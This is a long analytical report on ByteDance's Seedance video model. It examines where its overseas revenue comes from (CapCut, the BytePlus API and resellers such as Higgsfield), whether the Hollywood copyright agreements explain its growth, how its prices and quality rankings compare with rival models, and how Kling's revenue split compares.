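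Even so, the formula shows how the overseas share of revenue could have risen after June without any further shift in use. If overseas customers made half the calls throughout, but at first brought in only two-thirds as much revenue per call as Chinese customers, perhaps because many were running short tests, their share of revenue would have been 40%. If discounts in China and larger projects overseas then made average revenue per call equal in both markets, that share would have reached 50%.

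Revenue may also have been evenly split already in June and stayed that way into the autumn. If so, Chinese and overseas revenue grew at the same rate from July to October, and the overseas share did all its rising before the summer. ByteDance could tell which of these happened from monthly figures for calls and revenue, each divided by market.

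## Who pays for Seedance outside China

ByteDance earns money from foreign customers through its own apps, the BytePlus API, and other companies that resell the model. It doesn't publish revenue for any of these channels, but launch notices, price pages and customers' statements show who pays whom. One large reseller, the American company Higgsfield, has also announced enough about its business to test whether the reported growth is plausible.

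### App subscriptions

CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, was the first product to offer Seedance 2.0 abroad. It started in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, according to LatestLY's *Where You Can Access ByteDance's Dreamina Seedance 2.0 AI Video Tool*. CapCut then added Africa, the Middle East and more of South America on 25 March, Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April, according to its *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that only parts of Europe had access at first. When CapCut opened the model to American users, No Film School's *Seedance 2.0* noted that other platforms that added it that spring had also excluded them.

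In this channel, individuals and small businesses pay CapCut or Dreamina for a subscription or credits. Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026) reported that only some paying users could try the model at first. CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* reported that they could not use pictures or videos of real faces, which made the app less useful for professional work.

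Even so, the app could bring in a lot of money. CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users. If 1% of them paid $10 a month for access to Seedance, CapCut would take in about $74 million a month. That is more than half of the roughly $120 million at the low end of the previous section's illustrative range for overseas revenue, so it matters a great deal whether the November figures include the apps.

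If the November source compared October with May, CapCut had already reached all these regions before the comparison began, so most of the growth must have come from new customers and higher spending in markets that were already open.

### The BytePlus API

Companies that use the API pay BytePlus, usually by the token. Foreign customers include video-software companies, advertising agencies and platforms for AI-made dramas, according to 赵. They probably deal with BytePlus Pte. Ltd., whose address is a Singapore office tower, according to a security certificate from the certification firm DNV (2025). The certificate doesn't show which ByteDance company signs Seedance contracts.

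Amazon cloud customers can pay for Seedance through their Amazon bill. The AWS Marketplace listing, *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, names BytePlus as the seller and shows a price of $0.01 a month. This is a placeholder, since each buyer privately agrees a volume and a price with BytePlus and pays by use once that volume runs out. BytePlus's list prices are close to those in China, but under these private deals large foreign customers could be paying much less, or paying for extra features.

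One outside figure supports the list price that the first section inferred for Seedance 2.0. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, puts Seedance at $9 a minute with sound, compared with $24 for Google's Veo, according to Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report. Nine dollars a minute is $0.15 a second, the same as the price of 720p video at $7.00 per million tokens.

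### Platforms that resell the model

Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, offers Seedance to developers through their Cloudflare accounts. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* labels the model "Proxied", which means Cloudflare passes requests to another company's servers. Developers use a Cloudflare key and look up the price in Cloudflare's dashboard, so presumably they pay Cloudflare, which then pays its supplier. The supplier could be BytePlus or another reseller.

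ByteDance may know very little about the end users in such a chain. Its accounts could show thousands of developers in dozens of countries as a single American customer.

Higgsfield works similarly but on a much larger scale. The San Francisco company, whose engineering team has roots in Kazakhstan, started out building its own video model. It then switched to selling other companies' models through one product that also has tools for planning shots, keeping characters consistent and making advertisements. Customers buy subscriptions and credits from Higgsfield, which pays the companies that supply the models.

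### Higgsfield's revenue before and after Seedance 2.0

Higgsfield told Reuters in January, a month before Seedance 2.0 came out, that its annualized revenue had reached $200 million (*AI video startup Higgsfield hits $1.3 billion valuation with latest funding*, 2026). 赵 gives $230 million for the same month. Higgsfield announced $700 million in August (Higgsfield, 2026) and said in October that it had passed $1 billion in September (Higgsfield, 2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates $1.35 billion for the end of October in its profile *Higgsfield*.

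Higgsfield was already growing quickly before its valuation rose almost fourfold between the releases of Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, though 赵 cites that rise to suggest that Seedance transformed the company. The Next Web's *Higgsfield raised $400mn at $5.4bn, four times its January valuation* puts the company's annualized revenue at only about $20 million one year before the August announcement.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
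|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about $20 million | The Next Web |
| January 2026 | $200 million | Reuters |
| June 2026 | more than $500 million | 赵 |
| August 2026 | $700 million | Higgsfield |
| September 2026 | $1 billion | Higgsfield |
| End of October 2026 | $1.35 billion (estimate) | Sacra |

Higgsfield's revenue grew tenfold in the five months before Seedance 2.0 and three and a half times in the seven months after January, so its rise can't be credited to Seedance alone. The slower growth doesn't show that Seedance made no difference, because percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger.

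The same figures give a rough check on the November report. Steady growth from January to June would put Higgsfield at about $390 million in early May, which means its revenue grew about three and a half times by the end of October. The source claimed that Seedance's overseas revenue grew nearly fivefold over roughly the same period. That is believable for one of the most popular models at a major customer if the customer's whole business grew that fast. The check is not fully independent, because most of these numbers come from Higgsfield, which was raising money when it announced them.

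### How much of it reaches ByteDance

Higgsfield also sells Kling, Veo and several image and audio models. Its newest product, Supercomputer, divides a job among many models, including language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Higgsfield, October 2026). Seedance powers Higgsfield's main filmmaking tool, but Higgsfield hasn't published Seedance's share of its sales.

Suppose that Seedance clips brought in 40% of Higgsfield's October revenue of about $112 million, and that Higgsfield passed half of that to ByteDance, since BytePlus's price of $0.15 a second is half of Higgsfield's $0.30. ByteDance would then receive about $22 million a month from Higgsfield. That would be between a tenth and a fifth of overseas revenue, if overseas revenue is in the lower half of the range estimated earlier, about $120 million to $205 million.

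The true proportion could be higher. 赵 argues that Higgsfield sells video generation on its monthly plans at close to cost and profits from the tools around it. If so, ByteDance would receive well over half of what customers spend on Seedance.

Higgsfield's usage figures rule out the most extreme estimates. If all 12 trillion tokens it processes each month were Seedance 2.0 tokens at the list price of $7.00 per million, the bill would be $84 million, slightly more than the $83 million a month Higgsfield was earning in September. Sacra reports that Higgsfield had recently reached cash-flow break-even. It could hardly have done so while paying that bill as well as salaries and advertising, so either most of the tokens belong to other models or Higgsfield pays far less than list price.

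Advertising is the main use. 赵 writes that agencies supply 70% of Higgsfield's revenue but gives no source, and the figure isn't in Higgsfield's announcements. The Next Web supports the weaker claim that most of the money comes from businesses. Sacra adds that companies advertising products they sell directly to consumers have become important customers, so the 70% may cover advertisers in general, not just agencies.

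Sacra counts nearly 1 million paying Higgsfield subscribers in September. Annualized revenue of $1 billion works out to about $1,000 a year per subscriber, but some large companies spend more than $200,000, so a typical subscriber must pay much less than the average. Higgsfield claims 390 of the Fortune 500 as customers. A company could count as a customer because one marketing team bought a subscription, so the figure indicates how widely the product has spread but not how much large companies spend.

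Advertisers use a lot of video because they test many versions of the same message. Higgsfield's tools can make up to 100 variants for one product. At BytePlus's rate for Seedance 2.0, 100 variants of 15 seconds each would cost about $227, not counting failed attempts. Filming just one of them would normally cost far more.

### Hell Grind

Higgsfield's best-known use of Seedance is its own film, *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy. A team of 15 made it in Kazakhstan, reportedly in 14 days.

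*Hell Grind* played at a side event in Cannes and was not part of the film festival, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026) had presented it as a surprise of the festival, where ByteDance's cloud business hosted a showcase. Screen Daily listed a private industry preview on 16 May and a premiere at a local cinema, the Olympia, on 21 May.

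Higgsfield put the total cost of *Hell Grind* at just under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing, according to The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. The company, which was promoting its own product, estimated that a conventional budget would be $50 million. 赵 counted 115,446 recorded generations in the project files, which Higgsfield later made public. That works out at about $3.50 in computing costs per generation.

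It is unclear whether anyone paid $400,000. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggested that the budget reflects what the generations would cost a Higgsfield customer. Higgsfield's price of $0.30 a second is consistent with that. At that price, $400,000 buys 1.33 million seconds of video, or an average of 11.5 seconds per generation, a normal length for a model that makes clips of up to 15 seconds. At BytePlus's $0.15 a second, the average would be 23 seconds, which is longer than Seedance 2.0 can produce in one clip.

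Higher resolutions could also explain the cost. Some of the generations were probably images rather than video, or came from Higgsfield's own models. But if the $400,000 is a retail price for 720p video, ByteDance would have received at most about $200,000, and less if it gave Higgsfield a discount.

The files also show why a short finished video can bring in so much revenue. No Film School reported that the first episode took more than 16,000 clips to produce 253 shots, or about 63 clips per shot. One action sequence took 4,000 to 5,000 generations. By the end, the team had worked out better instructions and could finish some scenes in 10 or 20 generations. Other filmmakers can now learn from those instructions. That should reduce what each spends on discarded clips, but it may also encourage more of them to try.

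### Short dramas for foreign viewers

Chinese production companies also use Seedance to make serials for audiences abroad. The overseas market for short dramas of all kinds will exceed $6 billion in 2026, up more than 60% in a year, according to figures 赵 cites from Google and other companies. Tighter control of realistic AI dramas in China gave producers another reason to look abroad.

A studio founder told 钛媒体 that in April and May almost anything could earn money overseas, including old Chinese serials in which an AI model had replaced the actors' faces with foreign ones. By July so many Chinese teams had entered the market that some platforms were paying $1 or less per 10,000 views.

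At that rate, a series with 30,000 yuan in video generation costs would need about 44 million views to cover those costs alone. One producer's group made five series for foreign viewers, and one of them passed 40 million views. The income from this work was still less than 200,000 yuan. The founder now limits computing to a third of each production's budget.

The accounts come from a few people at struggling companies, and other producers may have done better. If these accounts are typical, dramas for foreign viewers probably added more to Seedance's growth in the spring than in the autumn. Much of this spending may count as Chinese revenue, since producers can buy from Volcano Engine wherever their viewers live.

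### Filmmakers and studio staff

Independent filmmakers are the most visible foreign users, though probably not the biggest spenders. Jason Zada, who is directing a horror film called *Terrarium* with Seedance, told the Los Angeles Times that 15 seconds of high-definition video costs about $5. Higgsfield charges $4.50 for that length at 720p, and BytePlus would charge $5.10 at 1080p if its token rate were the same. Both prices are close to Zada's figure, so it doesn't show which company he pays.

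Kavan Cardoza, whose YouTube fantasy series *The Chronicle of Bones* averages 3 million views an episode, told the newspaper that Seedance had become essential because it keeps characters looking the same from shot to shot. ByteDance gives some independent creators free monthly credits and early access to new features in return for feedback and publicity. Their films show that professionals like the model, but the free credits bring in no revenue.

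Studio employees are harder to count. Joel Kuwahara, the animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons*, said in the Miami Herald reprint that many studios have not approved Seedance but quietly let people use it, calling this "kind of a 'don't ask, don't tell' kind of a thing". He did not name any studios, and ByteDance declined to comment on its US expansion.

If Kuwahara is right, studios have an incentive to keep Seedance off their own accounts. An artist might pay for a personal subscription and expense it. An outside effects company might use Higgsfield and include the cost in its fee. In either case, ByteDance would earn money from a studio's film without having the studio as a customer, so even a complete customer list would understate Hollywood's use.

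Zada also said that ByteDance had quoted some major studios $2 million for unrestricted access. That is similar to the 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) that Chinese companies had to commit for the full version in the spring. The claim is secondhand, and a quote doesn't show that any studio bought access.

Amit Jain, who runs the rival video company Luma, told the newspaper that traditional studios might use Chinese models for early concept work but would never risk using them for a film like *Snow White*. Jain has an interest in saying so. Still, concept work needs much less video than a finished film, so unapproved use could be common in Hollywood yet bring in little money.

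### What counts as overseas

Because of these channels, the 50% share could depend heavily on how ByteDance classifies customers. For example, a Chinese drama company that pays BytePlus through a Singapore subsidiary would count as overseas by billing address, even though its staff work in China.

Chinese advertisers can likewise add to Chinese revenue when their advertisements target foreign markets. Kickart, a ByteDance tool that makes advertisements with Seedance, supports several Southeast Asian languages for Chinese merchants who sell abroad, according to 白's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* (2026).

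Higgsfield is a US reseller, so its spending counts as overseas under almost any definition, unless many of its users are in China. ByteDance would probably record all of that spending as American revenue, even though Higgsfield has users in 238 countries and territories and describes Europe as its largest region by usage. A breakdown by country based on billing addresses would therefore make the United States look more important than it is.

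A CapCut subscription covers more than Seedance, so it is hard to decide how much of the fee counts as Seedance revenue. A subscriber in Brazil may pay mainly for editing tools, or for the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro, which CapCut offers to paying users in South America and elsewhere, according to its *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5*. ByteDance could count the whole fee as Seedance revenue, none of it, or a part based on how many credits the subscriber spends on video.

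The table applies different rules to the same invented sales. Business customers with Chinese billing addresses spend 100 units. Those with foreign billing addresses also spend 100, including 20 from the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. App subscribers outside China pay another 30.

| What ByteDance counts | China | Overseas | Overseas share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales by billing address | 100 | 100 | 50% |
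| Business sales by where the customer's staff work | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Business sales by billing address, plus a third of foreign app fees | 100 | 110 | 52% |
| Business sales by billing address, plus all foreign app fees | 100 | 130 | 57% |

The share ranges from 40% to 57%, even though customer spending is the same in every row. The last two rows leave out app revenue in China. Including it would lower the share again if ByteDance counted it in the same way.

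The definition of overseas revenue affects the growth figure less than the share, provided that ByteDance used the same definition at the start and end of the six months. But if Chinese companies moved their accounts from Volcano Engine to BytePlus during that time, overseas revenue would have grown without any new foreign demand.

ByteDance could settle the first case by publishing how much of BytePlus's Seedance revenue comes from companies with Chinese parents. For resellers, it would need figures that only the resellers have, such as Higgsfield's spending on Seedance broken down by the end customer's country. For CapCut, ByteDance would have to disclose whether the 50% includes subscriptions and, if so, how much of each fee it assigns to Seedance.

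## Whether the Hollywood agreements explain the growth

36Kr's report offered a reason for the overseas growth. In 杨's retelling, overseas revenue rose quickly as ByteDance made breakthroughs with important foreign copyright holders. 凤凰网 went further, writing that these agreements had driven the growth. Both were referring to a memorandum ByteDance signed on 17 August with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large US studios and streaming companies, and to a deal between Disney and TikTok from earlier that month.

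Neither outlet attributes this explanation to the person close to Volcano Engine who supplied the growth figure. 李 reported the same numbers from a source described the same way, but didn't mention Hollywood. 李's item is only a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence, but the explanation may be 36Kr's own interpretation.

### From the February letters to the spring launch

The dispute began as soon as Seedance 2.0 came out. Filmmaker Ruairi Robinson alarmed Hollywood with a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he made with a two-line prompt (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026). Disney sent the first cease-and-desist letter (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026), and other studios followed. On 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards (AFP, *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*,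 2026) but didn't explain what would change.

The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February. It was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance had described the problem as users misusing other people's characters. The MPA replied that ByteDance itself had trained the model on its members' works without consent and released it without guardrails, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The complaint about training is harder to resolve, because a filter can stop Seedance from drawing SpongeBob but can't undo the use of a film as training material.

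The dispute held up sales abroad. In March, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that ByteDance had paused the global launch because of it. ByteDance was also short of chips, according to a Wired report cited in Exame's *ByteDance surpreende China com Seedance 2.0* (2026), so it might have struggled to serve users worldwide that month even without the letters.

Political pressure was growing too. On 17 March, two US senators, a Democrat and a Republican, urged ByteDance to shut the model down, according to *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026).

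ByteDance resumed its overseas launch about four months before the MPA signed any agreement. CapCut began offering Seedance 2.0 outside China in late March and in the United States on 7 April, and BytePlus opened the API a week later. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, told 36Kr that the API came at least two months after the model became popular because the company was working mainly on copyright protection. Cheng published the interview in English as *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*.

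### What the August agreements contain

The Disney deal came first, on 5 August. TikTok creators who opt in will make short videos with Disney characters for TikTok and for Verts, the Disney+ app's vertical video feed. TikTok will give creators material from hundreds of films and series. The companies' announcement, Disney's *New Collaboration Puts Fan Creativity Front and Center*, doesn't mention Seedance or generative AI. The companies plan to run a US pilot "in the coming months" and add other countries later.

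The marketing publication PPC Land (2026) noted that the companies had not specified which material creators would get or how they could use it. The companies also did not announce that creators could put the material into Seedance. ByteDance owns only 19.9% of TikTok's US business, where the pilot will start. The deal is therefore unlikely to have produced much Seedance revenue by early November. At most, it showed that the first studio to threaten ByteDance was willing to work with a company ByteDance had founded.

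Disney had previously made a deal that did cover AI video. According to Disney, it agreed in December 2025 to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, generate clips with more than 200 Disney characters for three years. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. PPC Land reports that OpenAI discontinued the Sora app in March 2026 and that the investment never went ahead.

The MPA memorandum sets up a shared framework for protecting copyright on Seedance and on ByteDance's image model, Seedream, as offered through TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and other services, according to TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal*. The MPA said the memorandum formalized progress from recent months. The MPA declined to disclose the safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance*.

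Neither article mentions a licence, a payment or a settlement of the complaint about training. The MPA represents the studios but doesn't own their films, so any licence would probably have to come from the studios. An advertiser that wants Spider-Man in a commercial still needs permission. The published list of services names ByteDance's consumer apps but not BytePlus, although "others" could include it.

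ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, before the memorandum, but 杨 and 凤凰网 also place the release after it, which makes the model look like a result of the agreement. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Now Live*, a vendor's blog post, gives the 31 July date too, after listing earlier launch dates that ByteDance had missed. The joint announcement by the MPA and ByteDance on 17 August cited Seedance 2.5 as evidence of better copyright protection. The new model and the agreement are both possible causes of the autumn growth, and they came only 17 days apart.

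### The case for the agreements

There are good reasons to think copyright affected revenue. The dispute had already delayed sales once, and it exposes the people who spend most on Seedance to legal claims and disrupted work. Tan told 36Kr that use is more than twice as high on weekdays as at weekends, which suggests that people mostly use it for work. An advertising agency could face a claim if a protected character appeared in a campaign. It could also lose the tool halfway through a project if a court ordered ByteDance to withdraw it.

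After the memorandum, a sudden lawsuit from the major studios was less likely, and an agency's lawyers could cite the document to reassure a nervous client. Large companies can also spend a great deal each, so a few dozen of them could raise revenue sharply without adding many users.

Higgsfield's figures offer some support for this explanation. Its annualized revenue grew by about 20% a month from January to June, then nearly doubled between August and the end of October, which is roughly 25% to 30% a month. Growth would be expected to speed up if the memorandum had led cautious customers to start buying. But Seedance 2.5 came out at almost the same time, and Higgsfield sells many other models.

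### The timing test

The six months before the 3 November report began on 3 May. The memorandum came 106 days later, leaving 78 days for it to affect revenue. If overseas revenue grew fivefold at a steady rate over the six months, it multiplied by about 2.5 before the memorandum and by about 2 afterwards.

The memorandum could explain all of the growth only if revenue stayed flat until mid-August and then grew by almost 90% a month. Tan's interview makes it very unlikely that revenue stayed flat over the summer. After Volcano Engine's conference on 23 June, Tan said that overseas markets already made up "almost half" of Seedance's total business. The article described Seedance 2.5 as due in July, so Tan made the remark before both August agreements.

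Tan's remark is the best evidence on timing because it comes from a named executive who could see the accounts. It also makes the November figure less surprising, because the share had only risen from almost half to half. 赵 claims, without giving a source, that the overseas share of calls had reached half by the end of June. This is consistent with Tan's remark but adds little, because 赵 may have got the number from it.

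Revenue in China is a useful comparison because an agreement with American studios should matter far more to an agency in London or New York than to a company making short dramas for phone viewers in China. If the memorandum had brought in many foreign customers, the overseas share of revenue should have jumped after August.

If "almost half" meant 47%, the ratio of overseas to Chinese revenue had to rise by only 13% over more than four months for the overseas share to reach 50% by November. If it meant 45%, the ratio had to rise by 22%. Discounts in China, which had appeared by September, might explain a change of that size without the Hollywood agreements.

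By contrast, if the overseas share rose from one-third in early May, one of the cases worked out earlier, to 47% by late June, the ratio of overseas to Chinese revenue rose 77% in less than two months. Overseas revenue may well have doubled after mid-August, but in that case Chinese revenue probably nearly doubled too. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance sold in both markets, would explain growth in both better than an agreement with the MPA would.

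The test depends on what Tan meant by "business". The question was about market share, and Tan could have meant use, customers or revenue. As a sales executive, Tan may also have rounded up. If the overseas share of revenue was actually 35% in June and has since risen to 50%, the ratio of overseas to Chinese revenue has grown by 86%, and the agreements could have played a large part.

### What could rescue the explanation

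ByteDance may have introduced the important safeguards well before it signed the August memorandum. The MPA described several months of constructive talks, and Tan's account of the API delay suggests that some of the work was finished by April. Copyright protection could then have helped overseas sales by making the launch possible. In that case, the filters and restrictions deserve the credit, and the memorandum mostly recorded what ByteDance had already done. Filters also remove some of the model's appeal, since some of the early excitement came from clips of famous actors and superheroes that a stricter model would block.

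Some large customers may have waited for the memorandum, but at least one didn't. Tan said in the same interview that agencies belonging to WPP, a British advertising group large enough to have many lawyers, were already working with ByteDance in many places. Any customers that did wait had 11 weeks to negotiate a contract, test the model and start spending heavily, which is a short time for a large company unless it had done most of the work beforehand.

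The memorandum also covers only some of the legal risk. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had called Seedance's use of performers' images a flagrant violation, according to Exame, and the union is not a party to the agreement. The MPA's signature therefore did little to protect an agency that might accidentally generate a film star's face.

Revenue could also have lagged behind use. If the overseas share of revenue was only 40% in June, as in the earlier example, the ratio of overseas to Chinese revenue has since risen by half. The agreements could explain that rise, but so could Chinese discounts and a faster switch to Seedance 2.5 abroad. If Tan meant revenue, there was no such lag.

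### The overseas launch and the closure of Sora

The simplest explanation for the spring growth is that foreign customers could finally buy the model. Revenue from a new product often multiplies in its first months because it starts near zero. Tan's remark also suggests that the overseas share rose early, as expected if this explanation is right.

Access may have opened more slowly than the official launch date suggests. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, a table that compares video models, still listed Seedance 2.0 as having no API. The entry may have been out of date, but it is consistent with 王's report from 4 June that the overseas API was not fully open. If BytePlus was still admitting customers in May and June, much of the launch effect would fall inside the six months that the November source described.

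OpenAI gave ByteDance another chance to gain users when it announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. People who had been making videos there needed a replacement just as CapCut was bringing Seedance to new countries. Professionals could save money by switching from Sora 2 Pro, which the June table lists at $30 a minute, since BytePlus's inferred rate for Seedance 2.0 is about $9 a minute for 720p video. Users of the standard Sora 2, which cost $6 a minute, would have paid about 50% more for Seedance.

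Sora users who wanted similar quality could also choose Google, however. In a ranking by Arena (2026), a site where people vote on unlabelled results, Google's best model had 1,372 points on 12 May and OpenAI's had 1,368. ByteDance led with 1,457. Sora's closure probably helped Seedance in the spring, but it removed only one competitor, and customers who left in March or April can't explain much growth in October.

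### Quality

Both sites rank models with the Elo rating system, which comes from chess. Voters see two clips made from the same prompt or image and choose the better one. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

Seedance 2.0 had a large lead over most competitors in the first half of the year. The April article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that it narrowly led HappyHorse-1.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Arena, while HappyHorse led most of Artificial Analysis's categories. By June the two were tied at 1,211 in Artificial Analysis's ranking of text-to-video models with sound, followed by Kling at 1,099 and Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,094. The ranking listed HappyHorse's API as "coming soon", so a company that wanted video of that quality had few alternatives to Seedance.

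That lead has since disappeared. In August, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,191 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, MiniMax's H3 scored 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 1,182, differences too small to establish a winner. By late October, seven models were nearly tied on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, scoring between 1,121 and 1,140. Seedance 2.5 was third with 1,138, Seedance 2.0 was seventh, and the other five models came from other companies.

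Quality is therefore a convincing explanation for why foreign customers chose Seedance in the spring, but a weaker one for why new customers chose it in the autumn. Existing customers may have stayed because their staff had learned to use it. Voters also judge one clip at a time, so the rankings don't measure some things professionals care about, such as whether a character still looks the same 20 shots later.

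### Price

The claim that Seedance costs $9 a minute against $24 for Veo is accurate but omits Google's cheaper version. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 at $9.07, Veo 3.1 at $24.00 and Veo 3.1 Fast at $9.00. The Fast version scored only 11 points below the standard one, so Google was already selling video of nearly the same quality as standard Veo for about the price of Seedance.

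Resolution matters even more. The table lists its prices as the cost of a minute at 1080p but labels the Seedance entry 720p. The entry's $9.07 matches BytePlus's inferred price for 720p. The October table's 1080p price for Seedance 2.0 is almost as high as Veo's.

| Artificial Analysis price per minute | August 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | $9.07 (720p) | $22.45 |
| Seedance 2.5 | not listed | $34.12 |
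| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $9.00 | $7.20 |
| MiniMax H3 | $7.80 | $4.80 (768p) |
| Gemini Omni Flash | $6.00 | $9.12 (version 1.1) |

Seedance's advantage in the summer was value for money. At a price of about $9 a minute, voters preferred Seedance 2.0 to Veo 3.1 Fast by 118 points, which means it won roughly two votes in three. By October, Seedance 2.5 cost seven times as much as H3 and did no better in the votes, although H3's lower resolution exaggerates the price difference. Seedance had never been the cheap option in China either, where it cost nearly twice as much as comparable domestic models, according to Cheng.

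Some independent filmmakers told the Los Angeles Times that Seedance was more cost-effective than other tools. That can be true despite its high list price, because filmmakers also pay for the takes they throw away. A model that needs five attempts to produce a usable shot costs less overall than one that needs 20 attempts at half the price per attempt.

Higher prices can also raise revenue without new customers or more video. At 1080p, a customer who moves from Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 pays 52% more for the same amount of video. This could account for a good part of any growth after July.

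### What monthly figures by country would show

ByteDance could separate most of these causes using its monthly revenue for each country, split among the apps, BytePlus and resellers. CapCut's staggered launch makes the effect of availability fairly easy to measure. If availability was the main cause, app revenue should have risen first in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, then in Europe, and last in the United States, each time within weeks of the local launch.

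If Sora's closure contributed to Seedance's growth, it should have added the most where Sora had many paying users. Growth should also have jumped a second time in countries that had Seedance before Sora users lost access, since the launch can't explain a second jump there.

If the memorandum contributed to the growth, spending by large American and European companies should have risen faster after 17 August, while spending by small customers and companies in China should not have. The dates of new contracts would be better evidence, especially if several companies had finished testing in the summer but signed only after the announcement. Growth caused by Seedance 2.5 should have started in early August, both in China and abroad, and revenue per second of video should have risen as customers switched to it.

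Monthly revenue totals would be too coarse to separate the effects of the new model and the memorandum, because they arrived within three weeks of each other. ByteDance would need weekly figures for each version of Seedance, with global resellers such as Higgsfield counted separately.

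## How the share compares with competitors and with ByteDance as a whole

ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts, but some of its competitors do. Kling is the closest match for Seedance, because it is also a Chinese video model with customers in advertising, film and short drama. Its parent company, Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong. Kling reportedly earns 70% to 75% of its revenue abroad, so Seedance's reported 50% looks low by comparison. There is good evidence for Kling's total revenue, but its regional split is no better supported than Seedance's.

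### Kling's revenue

Kling brought in 1.04 billion yuan ($150 million) in 2025, or 0.7% of Kuaishou's revenue, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026). A July stock exchange filing, Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), puts Kling's revenue at about 1.1 billion yuan. The higher figure might include sales to other parts of Kuaishou, which group accounts leave out, because the filing treats Kling as the separate company it will become after a reorganization.

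Kling sells subscriptions to semi-professional creators and API access to companies. Sacra lists monthly plans from $10 to $179.99 and more than 30,000 business clients at the end of 2025. Kling also had over 60 million registered creators. Its revenue works out to about $4 per creator per year, so most of them must pay nothing.

The table shows how revenue has grown since then. The first figure is from Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, the second from KrASIA's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI seeks fresh funding ahead of planned 2027 IPO*, and the last two from the DoNews column *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

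| Quarter | Kling's revenue | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 340 million yuan | 113 million yuan |
| First quarter of 2026 | more than 650 million | 217 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | more than 850 million | 283 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 850 million (brokers' forecast) | 283 million |

Kling's rapid growth probably ended around March, although DoNews treats the third quarter as the point where it stalled. According to the July filing, Kling's revenue in March was running at about $500 million a year, or 283 million yuan a month. The monthly average for the second quarter was barely higher. Volcano Engine's salespeople were signing up Chinese drama companies for Seedance 2.0 at around the same time that Kling's growth slowed.

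Kling's growth may have resumed since. Kuaishou's chief executive told analysts in November that Kling's gross billings had risen after the full launch of Kling 4.0, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026). That launch was on 15 October, so the increase came after the third quarter. Billings include subscriptions that customers have paid for but not yet used, so they can rise before revenue does.

### Where Kling's customers are

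The 70% to 75% figure comes from 赵, who wrote in August that Kling's foreign revenue came especially from North America. 赵 gave no source. In the same sentence, 赵 described Kling as close to $1 billion in annualized revenue, about twice what the second-quarter results imply. 赵 also mentioned a plan to raise $2 billion, although investors had already agreed in July to invest almost $2.8 billion. 赵 may have relied on older material or on Kling's own ambitions, and the regional split could have the same origin.

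Other evidence suggests that Kling is popular abroad. Sacra reports that its app reached first place in Apple's App Store in 42 countries in May 2026, and that creators from 122 countries entered its competition. But people who never pay can also download the app or enter the competition, so these figures can't confirm what share of revenue comes from abroad.

Kuaishou's accounts, which divide the whole group into a domestic and an overseas segment, provide only an uncertain check on Kling's foreign share. The overseas segment earned revenue of 1,305 million yuan in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 1,295 million a year earlier. If 70% of Kling's revenue that quarter was foreign and Kuaishou counted it in this segment, Kling contributed 238 million yuan. Assuming Kling earned little abroad in late 2024, the rest of the overseas business would then have shrunk by roughly 18%. That would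 conflict with Kuaishou's description of steady overseas growth that quarter, including higher sales in its Brazilian shopping business.

Kling lost 1.9 billion yuan in 2025, while Kuaishou's overseas segment had an operating loss of only 76 million. This also suggests that Kuaishou probably books most of Kling as domestic, including subscriptions from American users, because it runs the business from China. The accounts don't define the two segments or specify which one includes Kling, so readers can't tell from them how much of Kling's revenue is foreign.

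ByteDance could instead be overstating its overseas share, if it counts BytePlus's sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as overseas. Two companies with identical customers could therefore report very different overseas shares.

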